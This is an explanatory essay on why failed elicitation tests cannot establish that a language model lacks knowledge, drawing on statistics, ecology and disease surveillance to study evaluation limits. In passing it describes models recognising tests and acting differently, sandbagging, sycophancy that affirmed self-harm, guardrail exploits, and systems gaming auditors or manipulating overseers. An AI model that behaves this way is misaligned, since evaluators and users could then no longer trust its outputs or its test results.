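# Why failed elicitation cannot establish that a model lacks knowledge

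## What it means to say that a model lacks knowledge

A restriction claim denies that a model has knowledge or ability in a stated domain. The domain can be fairly benign, such as psychology, or dangerous, such as the cultivation of a pathogen. People who build, test or regulate AI systems sometimes need to make such claims. For example, a developer might claim that a system for proving theorems or designing bridges has no working model of people, meaning that it has no information about what they want, what they notice or which mistakes they tend to make. The developer might also claim that the system has no working model of itself, meaning that nothing in it represents the fact that it is a computer program that people train, test and can switch off.

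When testers report that a model lacks some knowledge, their evidence is usually that it failed to answer questions about it. But a model can fail to answer a question for many reasons besides ignorance.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant system

The most familiar reason for asking whether a model lacks knowledge is fear of misuse. If a model doesn't know how to make a biological weapon, nobody can get that knowledge out of it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, notes that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars, and that several developers can no longer use their own evaluations to rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

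In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the case for wanting AI systems to be ignorant of people. They use "human model" to mean any model, inside an AI system, of human preferences or other aspects of human thought and behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. Suppose engineers want a very capable system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They first test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on data for invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, its most likely way to produce a design that looks good is to produce a good design. If it also has a model of what human reviewers approve of, it could instead produce a bad design that looks good, which may be easier than producing a good one. The reviewers' approval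 is then weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The more mutual information the system's outputs share with the human judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is.

*Thoughts on Human Models* also raises a concern about bugs. Engineers who make a mistake in building a system would prefer the resulting misbehaviour to have nothing to do with people, and a reversed sign in an objective about puzzles is less alarming than one in an objective about human preferences. A system with a good psychological model can also hide its activity from overseers, or manipulate them, much more easily. The paper does not present these arguments as decisive. It acknowledges that a system with no model of people may be hard to put to good use, and that modelling people may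 turn out to be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

Something similar holds for a system's knowledge of itself. Some frontier models can now recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. To do this, a model must represent itself as being under test. Singapore AISI cites Claude 4.6, in which the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much explicit awareness of testing that it concluded its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

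All of these benefits depend on the knowledge being absent. A system that models people in detail and merely never mentions them provides none.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most restriction claims today concern large language models. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a compact description of how these work. At the core is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values inside it, the parameters (or weights). The function takes in a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the function turns the scores into probabilities, typically with the softmax formula:

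P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the highest-scoring token is almost certain to be picked, and raising the temperature makes the other tokens more likely. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the list and runs the function again, generating text one token at a time. Because sampling is random, asking the same question a hundred times can produce a hundred different answers.

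Training sets a model's parameters. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them over weeks or months to make the model better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which developers use to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or specialise in a subject.

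The prompt is the text that a user or tester supplies. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have space to do this. Engineers can also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory, a search tool or a way to run code.

Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to show what it knows or can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI is similarly broad. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and the code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and extra computation when the model answers. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to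 use the model.

Testers with black-box access to a model can choose its inputs and observe its outputs. Testers with white-box access can also read and alter its parameters and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt.

### One success and any number of failures

To say that a model lacks a piece of knowledge means that no method of eliciting it would work, whatever the prompt, sampling settings, tools or training. The model can produce the knowledge if at least one method works, so a single success proves that it can. A thousand failures don't prove that it can't, because the number of possible methods has no practical limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and each can be tried with different sampling settings or after further training.

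Restriction claims are wider still, because they cover a whole domain. To claim that a system has no model of people is to claim that no method in E yields any K in that domain. Testers try only some questions about people and some ways of asking them, so they can miss knowledge that an untried question or method would have revealed.

Better models and better tests have not removed the problem. As of July 2026, Singapore AISI judged that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can only bound capability from below. The Singapore AISI review gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed the extent of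 GPT-4o's sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

A correct answer establishes that a model has knowledge only if the model didn't produce it by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It could produce any correct answer, but that wouldn't show that it knows anything. The likelihood of a lucky answer depends on the question. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing one particular five-token answer is about 3 in 10²⁴, so a model that gives a specific and unusual answer almost certainly didn't do so by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess between the two answers is right half the time.

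The prompt can also supply the answer. In another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, the user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's output is correct, but it is not evidence that the model can add.

It is harder to detect when a prompt has taught the model what it was meant to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) describes a model that can add, and that can also multiply once the prompt explains and demonstrates how to multiply using addition. The prompt may have revealed an ability to multiply or created one, and the paper treats telling revealed from learned capabilities as an open research problem. Stated exactly, then, the asymmetry is that one success proves the model had K available, provided that the success did not come from luck or from the tester's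 teaching.

### What "knows" can mean

Testers also need to decide what counts as knowing K. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition is that a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. This is easy to apply, but if testers take "can answer" to mean "did answer when we asked", every failed test counts as ignorance by definition, however poor the test was. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear account of what kind of knowledge these models acquire or when to attribute it to them. It proposes a philosophical notion of tacit knowledge, which directs attention to the structures inside the network that might causally explain its behaviour.

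Harding and Sharadin begin by distinguishing competence from performance. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room or when distracted, but he has not lost the ability. To preserve this distinction, they define a model as able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. These conditions include the form of the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software.

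An output counts as an attempt at addition if the best explanation of it is that the model was doing addition. Calling this "trying" doesn't imply intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the relevant part of the question changes (23 becomes 24) and stay the same when only the wording does. A stock refusal fails this test because it is the same whatever the numbers are. It is therefore excluded from the count, whereas an ordinary benchmark would score it as a wrong answer.

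On this definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds in some set of conditions, and it lacks the ability only if no such set exists. The evaluation procedure that Harding and Sharadin build on the definition tries several sets of conditions, so it can establish that a model has an ability. It cannot establish that a model lacks one, because the model might succeed in conditions that nobody tried.

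A more recent paper, *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. An untouched glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. For an AI system, the paper considers p(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given features π of the situation and internal properties θ of the system. A capability is a pattern in how that probability varies with the difficulty of the task, and a propensity is a pattern in how it varies with incentives, such as who seems to be asking and why. A chatbot's refusal to explain explosives is therefore evidence about its propensities, but it provides very little evidence about its capabilities.

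Voudouris and colleagues insist that evaluators specify which system they are measuring, because a model behind a content filter can have a capability that the filtered product never displays, just as a glass in a protective box is still fragile. They accept that, on their view, a system might be capable of producing a harmful chemical synthesis route and never reveal it in any test that ethics permits. They suggest measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They say the main scientific challenge is finding that shared structure. This approach also seems better suited to skills than to facts, because evaluators can extrapolate from easier arithmetic problems to harder ones, but not from easier facts to the name of a particular reagent.

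Anwar and colleagues distinguish three claims an evaluator might make about a capability: that it is completely absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. Restriction claims are of the first type, and one genuine success is enough to refute them, even if the model fails everywhere else in the domain. A low benchmark score cannot establish complete absence, partly because a model can score low when it lacks the capability, when it misunderstands the request, or when safety fine-tuning suppresses a capability it has. Anwar and colleagues also say that stronger methods, prompting and fine-tuning, often reveal capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

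They also show that whether a model has a capability can depend on how capability is defined. If it is defined by behaviour over some set of inputs, a model that never adds correctly on those inputs lacks addition. If it is defined by internal computation, the same model has the capability as long as some circuit in the network (a connected part that carries out a particular computation) can add, even if no input ever activates it. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this model and both be right by their own definitions.

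### Five claims of absence

Given this much disagreement over the word, it is safer to state exactly what one is denying. The following five claims run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model does not state K when asked.
2. No reasonable prompt yields K.
3. Modest training does not yield K.
4. The parameters do not encode K.
5. The model cannot work K out from what it has or can look up.

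An invented case shows how much these differ. Suppose a developer takes a collection of standards, manuals and design files, removes everything that looks like psychology, trains an engineering system on the rest, and then claims that the system knows nothing about how people think. Let K be the fact that a typical adult can repeat back about seven random digits after hearing them once.

A tester asks how many random digits an adult can repeat, and the model replies that it has no information about human memory, so Claim 1 holds. A second tester pastes in a half-finished specification for a door keypad, and the model continues it by limiting entry codes to seven digits because users cannot keep longer ones in mind. Claim 2 is therefore false. The model learned this fact from keypad specifications that the developer's filter had missed, and it produces the fact only when prompted with similar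 text. Claim 1 can also hold while Claim 2 is false when a model refuses to answer. Singapore AISI mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 production AI systems.

Anyone who makes claim 2 needs to define "reasonable". A prompt that contains the answer does not count. A string of gibberish that an optimisation program found by trial and error may count, depending on who might search for one.

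Now suppose that no prompt works, including the keypad specification. Researchers fine-tune the model on a few hundred questions and answers about other things in the manuals, such as doorway widths and handrail heights. None of the examples mention memory. When the researchers repeat the original question, the model answers "about seven". Claim 2 was true of the original model, but claim 3 is false. The word "modest" matters in claim 3 because enough training can teach a model almost anything. The claim therefore only makes sense with a stated limit on the amount of training and with training examples that leave K out.

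Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on their convention the fine-tuned system is a different model. Claim 3 is therefore, oddly, about models closely related to the original rather than the original itself. It still matters because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train them further, and a misuser may well run one of these related models.

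Even if fine-tuning fails too, the fact may still be in the parameters. A researcher with white-box access might find a pattern in the activations that separates true statements about digit memory from false ones, even though the model never produces the true one. Experiments on recall have found encoded facts that models fail to produce. There is also evidence that facts can be located inside a network. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* describes work in which Meng and colleagues identified internal representations of particular facts and edited them, which changed the model's output for both the target prompt and others with a similar meaning. Claim 4 is about what the model contains, so it needs evidence from inside the network or from the record of what went into the training.

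Finally, suppose that the developer was thorough enough that no text about memory span reached the model, and that the parameters do not encode K. The system has access to the maintenance logs of ten thousand keypads. When an engineer asks it to recommend a code length, it finds that entry errors rise steeply once codes exceed seven digits. It has worked out K from data that nobody would have classified as psychology, and with a web search tool it could have found K with one query. So claim 5 is false even though claim 4 is true.

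The order is only rough, because a prompt that includes the keypad logs can lead a model to produce K even if the model never encoded it. In that case claim 2 is false while claim 4 is true. A genuine success establishes that the model could arrive at K, but not whether it had stored K or derived it on the spot. For some purposes that difference doesn't matter.

How strong a claim someone needs depends on the purpose. For a company that wants its customer service chatbot to avoid medical advice, claim 2 is enough, applied to the whole product with its filters in place. For a downloadable model's knowledge of a dangerous pathogen, claim 3 is the minimum, and if an attacker can supply scientific papers and software tools, the claim needed is closer to claim 5.

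The independent audit in *Thoughts on Human Models* has the strictest requirement, because a system that can build a model of its reviewers is hardly better than one that already has one. Kumar and Garrabrant recognize that this requirement is hard to meet, since the task itself can carry information about people. A transit network is designed for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. They suggest that a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, one that a program builds by rule, would be much less likely to develop human models than a system trained on text and video that people made.

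## What a run of failed attempts is worth as evidence

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for a piece of knowledge, K, and it fails every time. The model might still know K but produce it so rarely that 300 attempts were too few to see a success. Or the attempts might be of a kind that would never reveal K. More attempts help only with the first problem.

### What 300 failures leave open

Let r be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n failures can ask how large r could be before such a run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so they set (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for r:

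r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is almost exactly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and advised using it when n is above 30.

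After 300 failures and no successes, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.99%, and the rule of three gives 1%. So a model that succeeds about once in a hundred attempts could still have failed all 300 times. If the public makes a million attempts of the same kind, about 10,000 could succeed.

The bound is the top of a range, and using it as an estimate is a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds in further calculations out of caution can lead to worse decisions. For example, suppose a company compares a model that has failed 30 times out of 30 with one that has failed 300 times out of 300. Judged by the bounds, the first looks about ten times as dangerous, although the only difference is the amount of testing. They recommend starting from whatever is already known about the likely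 rate. Assuming ignorance doesn't work well either, because different ways of expressing it give different answers. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 300 failures imply about 3,300 expected successes per million attempts. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives about half that.

Ruling out a lower success rate takes proportionately more testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 299 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 299,572 for 0.001%. The eight public test suites Kaur audited have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Even a run with no successes on the largest suite is compatible with a success rate of 0.14%, or one in 701.

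Kaur nevertheless thinks that critics of these tests go too far. If a model misbehaves on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no misbehavior shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

### Testing a claim of absence formally

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers choose a threshold, the success rate at which the capability would start to matter. They assume that the model is at or above the threshold, and reject this assumption only if such a model would rarely have so few successes. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% significance level, 299 attempts with no successes are enough to reject the assumption. If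 one attempt succeeds, the testers need 473 attempts in total.

This test can only show that a capability is rare, which falls short of a restriction claim. Policy often depends on the weaker claim, but Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that developers don't always have the evidence even for that. When they applied the test to published data, several widely cited evaluations were too small to support a conclusion at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, 50 attempts cannot show that the success rate is below 1%, even if every attempt fails, because zero successes in 50 is compatible with a rate of 5.8%.

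The paper also offers the sequential probability ratio test as a way to reduce the number of attempts. Testers don't fix that number in advance. After each attempt, they compare how probable the results so far would be at the threshold rate and at some much lower rate, and they stop once one probability is large enough relative to the other. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

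Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities at once. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 of them, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, on average one will be cleared by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so with 20 capabilities and a threshold of 1%, each needs 597 failed attempts in a row instead of 299. The less strict Simes correction compares the ranked results with a rising series of cut-offs.

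*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice. It concerns uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful, and it says that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. The two papers start from different assumptions. Researchers running an uplift study normally assume that the model gives no help until the data show otherwise, so a stricter standard makes it harder to report a danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is there, which means that a stricter standard makes it harder to declare safety. Anyone reading a claim of absence should therefore check which assumption the testers began with. If they assumed no danger and then found "no significant difference", their study may have been too small to detect one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks for an equivalence test in such cases, which requires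 researchers to show that the effect lies inside limits they set beforehand.

### When 300 attempts are fewer than they look

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. In the extreme case, testers send a model the same prompt 300 times at a temperature close to zero. They get nearly the same output each time, so they have in effect made one attempt.

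Public test suites have a milder version of this problem, because many of their prompts come from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.57% to nearly 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is a rule of thumb and prefers statistical models that represent the families directly.

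According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone would have to start over without using anything the first tester learned. So a report that experts "made 10,000 attempts" over 20 separate campaigns describes only 20 trials. If all of them failed, the upper bound on the chance that a new campaign would succeed is about 14%. Expert testing is still useful, because a good campaign may be far more likely than a fixed prompt to reveal what the model knows.

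The bound also covers only attempts that resemble those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. A model could fail on every kind of prompt in the test and succeed on every other kind, and no number of failures in the test would reveal this. In the invented case of the engineering system that had absorbed a fact about human memory from keypad specifications, the 300 direct questions about memory limit how often direct questions could work, but not how often half-finished specifications could.

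### From a low success rate to missing knowledge

How often a model succeeds is a separate question from whether it has K, and the same result can be evidence for a lower success rate while also showing that the model has K. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's success rate is 1% or 0.5%, and it succeeds once in 520 attempts. By Kaur's formula, that single success favors the lower rate by a factor of almost seven, because at 1% the testers would expect about five successes. But the success also proves that the model has K, provided that it didn't come from luck or from the prompt.

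If the model lacks K, its success rate is zero, luck aside. If the model has K, its success rate is the detection probability, p, which is the chance that an attempt reveals K. A run of 300 failures could therefore mean that K is absent, or that K is present and p is below about 1%. The failures alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the testers need to learn about p in some other way.

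Once they have a value for p, Bayes' rule says how far the failures should move them. Let π be the probability, before any testing, that the model has K. After n independent failures the probability is

P(has K | n failures) = π(1 − p)ⁿ / [π(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − π)]

If π is 0.5 and p is 0.3, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge from 50% to 41%, five lower it to 14%, and ten to 2.7%. So ten failures are quite convincing evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, even though each attempt would miss it 70% of the time if it were there.

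The starting probability matters too. For a model trained on a broad sample of the web, the chance that it has picked up a given well-known idea in psychology is surely nearer 99% than 50%. Starting from 99%, ten failures leave a probability of 74%, and the testers need 23 failures to get below 3%. If p really is 0.3 on every attempt and the attempts are independent, a modest amount of testing overcomes even a strong presumption that the model has the knowledge.

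### Absence of evidence

People often respond to a failed search by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to an 1895 dispute over boulders in England that did not match the local rock. One writer had argued that an ice sheet could not have carried them, because it would have left a bank of debris and there was none. He suggested that Danish pirates had brought them as anchors. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and had a good reason to. He argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly any existed.

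Taken literally, the slogan is false. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings on reasoning, gives a short proof. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is a weighted average of its probability after a success and its probability after a failure, so a failure must lower the probability if a success would raise it. Brewer reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that the drop is large when the evidence was very likely to turn up and tiny when it wasn't. In the formula above, a single failure with p = 0.9 lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. With p = 0.01, it falls only to 49.7%, which can be treated as no change for most purposes.

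The medical statisticians Altman and Bland, who made the slogan famous among doctors, were worried about the second kind of case. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the difference the doctors cared about existed and, by the usual definition of significance, the same chance if the treatments were identical. Its "negative" result was therefore equally likely either way and carried no information about whether that difference existed.

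Kaur makes the general point by comparing two rates: the chance that a procedure finds something that is there, and the chance that it appears to find something that isn't. If the two are equal, a failure is not evidence either way, however high the rates are. When K is as specific as a reagent or a date, a model that lacks it will almost never produce it by luck, so the second rate is close to zero and only the first, p, matters.

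Many weak studies can also miss the same real effect. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant benefit, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate streptokinase because most of the individual trials had "failed".

Brewer thinks that Sober's account leaves something out. Geologists who study when continental plates began to move have so little surviving rock that they can't expect to find much, yet they still treat missing rocks as evidence that the process hadn't started. Brewer defends this practice as fruitful, because taking the absence seriously makes geologists ask whether the rocks could have formed and then eroded, and how they would know. AI testers can likewise treat a puzzling failure as a good reason to find out why K didn't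 appear. But they shouldn't use this fruitfulness to support a restriction claim, because raising useful questions doesn't make a hypothesis more probable.

### Failures that no repetition can fix

The calculation in which ten failures left a 2.7% chance that the model has K assumed that every attempt had a 30% chance of revealing K. Usually nobody knows the chance of success per attempt. The method might also have a blind spot, meaning it cannot reveal K at all. Let b be the probability of a blind spot, given that the model has K. The probability of n failures from a model that has K is then b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ, which replaces (1 − p)ⁿ in Bayes' rule. As n grows, this probability approaches b instead of zero.

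Here are the results for a starting probability of 50%, with p = 0.3 whenever there is no blind spot:

| Failed attempts | Probability that the model has K, if b = 0 | The same, if b = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 43% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 16.7% |

With a 20% chance of a blind spot, the probability that the model has K never falls below 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%. Ten failures bring it most of the way to that limit, and another 990 barely lower it further. By the tenth failure, if the model does have K, there is a 90% chance that K is in the blind spot, so an eleventh attempt would probably fail even then.

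Trying a different method provides much more evidence than repeating the same one. Suppose a second method has the same sensitivity as the first and its own, independent 20% chance of a blind spot. After ten failures with the first method, an eleventh lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge from 18.2% to 17.8%, while one failure with the second method lowers it to 14.5%. If testers can make only ten attempts and all of them fail, the probability falls to 10% with five attempts per method, compared with 18.2% with all ten using one method. With unlimited attempts, the two methods together can lower it to 3.8%, and a third such method would lower it to below 1%.

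People can easily overestimate how different two methods are. If the second method is blind in half of the cases where the first is, failures of both can lower the probability that the model has the knowledge only to 9%, well above 3.8%. Rewording a question probably changes less than this, because a model that has learned to refuse every request about a pathogen will also refuse the reworded ones. Asking for a continuation of a document is a bigger change. Training the model or reading its activations is bigger still, because neither depends on whether the model refuses requests.

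The 20% and 30% figures are invented. A real restriction claim would need a basis for both, and other fields have spent decades working out how to estimate numbers like these.

### Toads, snakes and sick cattle

A field biologist who hears no toads at a pond doesn't know whether the pond has none or whether they were quiet that night. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) shows how to estimate the probability of detecting a species where it is present from the survey itself, as long as surveyors visit each site several times while the animals neither arrive nor leave.

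Let ψ be the chance that a site has toads, and p the chance that surveyors hear them on a single visit if they are there. If five visits give the record 01010, where 1 marks a visit when the surveyors heard toads, the toads must have been there all along. The probability of that record is ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p). A record of 00000 means either that all five visits missed the toads or that there were none, so its probability is ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ). Ecologists multiply these probabilities across all the sites and find the values of ψ and p that make the whole set of records most likely. They can learn how often a visit misses from the sites where someone heard toads at least once, because every silent visit there was a miss.

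MacKenzie and colleagues tried this on records from 29 wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers had listened for three minutes at a time after sunset. Over an average of about nine visits per site, the volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites. The model estimated that toads were present at 49%. For spring peepers, which the volunteers seldom missed, the model raised the figure only from 83% to 85%.

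AI testers could use the same design, with facts in place of ponds and questions in place of visits. They would ask about each of a thousand facts in a domain in ten independent ways, then use the facts the model got right at least once to estimate how many others it knew but never produced. The estimate assumes that there are no false detections, so lucky guesses would distort it. It also assumes that the questions can detect any fact the model knows. If none of them can elicit a known fact, all ten attempts fail and the fact is counted as unknown. Even without such blind spots, MacKenzie and colleagues found that when the chance of detecting a species that was present (p) was below about 0.15 per visit and surveyors made fewer than seven visits, the data often couldn't distinguish empty sites from missed ones.

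Restriction claims face a worse problem. If testers get nothing from any of their questions, every row is zeros and there is no informative site from which to estimate p. *Inferring the absence of a species* (Kery, 2002) deals with this by estimating p only from sites where the species was known to live. Kery made 645 visits to 87 sites in search of three European snake species, and found that p depended heavily on population size. A visit had a 70% chance of finding an asp viper where the population was large and a 23% chance where it was small. For the smooth snake in small populations, the chance was 9%.

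When nobody knows whether a site has snakes, Kery recommends assuming that any population there is small. It then takes 12 visits without a sighting to infer with 95% confidence that asp vipers are absent, 26 for grass snakes and 34 for smooth snakes. If any viper population were assumed to be large, three visits would be enough. The same caution applies to AI models, because a fact that appeared a few times in the training data is probably harder to elicit than one that appeared thousands of times. Testers who estimate p from famous facts will make too few attempts to find obscure ones.

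Veterinary authorities face a problem closer to a restriction claim, since they have to declare a whole country free of a disease after testing some of its animals. The World Organisation for Animal Health sets the rules for this in its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* (2011), which defines "confidence" as the probability that the surveillance would detect infection if the population had it. The *Code* notes that this depends on an assumed prevalence, meaning how common the disease would be if it were present. If inspectors assume that at least 1% of animals would have it, and their test catches 90% of infected animals, they need 332 clean results for 95% confidence. If the test catches only half, they need 598.

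For a claim that a model knows nothing about a domain, the assumed prevalence is the share of the domain's facts that the model would know if it knew any. Testers rarely state this share, though the number of questions they need depends on it. A model that has learned psychology from ordinary text would know a large part of any textbook, so a few dozen well-chosen questions would reveal this knowledge if p is high. A model that has learned only one leaked page about a pathogen would know very little of the domain, and a sample of 300 questions could easily miss it. Even if testers rule out a prevalence of 1% on a list of 50,000 facts, the model could still know nearly 500 of them.

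Infection also clusters in herds, buildings and farms, and WOAH's *Animal health surveillance* (2022) tells survey designers to allow for this. Knowledge must cluster as well, because a model learns facts from documents. Three hundred questions spread thinly over a domain may all miss the one cluster that matters.

The surveillance behind polio-free certification includes a check on p. The World Health Organization requires at least three years without wild poliovirus in a region, during which health services must look for every child with sudden limp paralysis. Other conditions, such as the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome, also cause this paralysis, so a working system should find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a country reports no paralysis from polio or any other cause, the most likely explanation is that its health services aren't looking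 for cases.

### Planting something to find

The easiest step for AI testers to copy is running the search where they already know the answer, which Kaur calls a positive control. The testers apply exactly the same procedure they used on the model in question to a reference model that certainly has the capability, and count how often it works. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate, and says that nobody can weigh a null result without it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks for a looser version of this in its template for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The argument must explain why the evaluation was sufficient, for example by showing that the testers followed best practice for guarding against deliberate underperformance. A measured detection rate would be a better explanation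 than a list of precautions.

One team could train a copy of the model on an invented fact, teach it not to volunteer the fact, and hand it to a second team that doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have run similar experiments with planted hidden abilities. But the first team has to plant many facts, because the zero-success bound also applies to misses. If the second team finds all of 20 planted facts, the procedure's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. At that miss rate, if we start from even odds that a model has K and the procedure finds nothing, there is still a 12% chance that the model has K. To show a miss rate below 1%, the second team would have to find 299 planted facts without missing one.

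Kery studied wild snakes in their usual places, and a veterinarian who doubts a blood test can examine the animal after slaughter. AI testers have no comparable way to collect facts that a model learned in ordinary training and never shows. The natural examples they do have are facts that some earlier test elicited, so they are probably easier to elicit than the rest. A planted fact also differs from a naturally learned one because the model learned it late, from a few examples written for the purpose. Kaur adds that if a model recognises a test and holds back, the true detection probability will be lower than the one measured on the reference model.

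Testers can make failed attempts somewhat better evidence by also asking about neighbouring facts, which the model almost certainly learned from the same sort of text as K, and checking that it can state them. Polio surveillance uses other kinds of paralysis in much the same way. Brewer describes similar reasoning by a geologist, Robert Stern, who argues that because traces of plate movement survive from before and after a certain period, they should also survive from the period itself if the plates were moving then. Brewer objects that something peculiar to that period might have destroyed them. This objection applies especially to language models, because a developer can train a model not to talk about pathogens without affecting its answers about ordinary microbiology.

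## What no black-box test can rule out

Planted facts and questions about neighbouring facts help testers estimate how often a test would reveal K. Both methods rely on the model behaving similarly on tested and untested prompts. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved that testers cannot in general avoid this assumption by choosing their questions more cleverly, even if they use each answer to decide what to ask next. This is true even for very small and simple models.

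### The hidden interval

Wu and colleagues treat the model as a fixed black box. Testers send it inputs, and a judge scores the responses. A capability is any summary of how the model would behave across a family of tasks, such as its average error. The testers must estimate that summary from a limited number of queries. The setup otherwise favors them, since they know the entire task family, can adapt each query to earlier results, can choose queries at random, and can even ask about things outside the family.

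In the impossibility proof, the models are Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) of limited size. Each input is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the model answers each with 0 or 1. The testers want to know how many inputs produce a 1.

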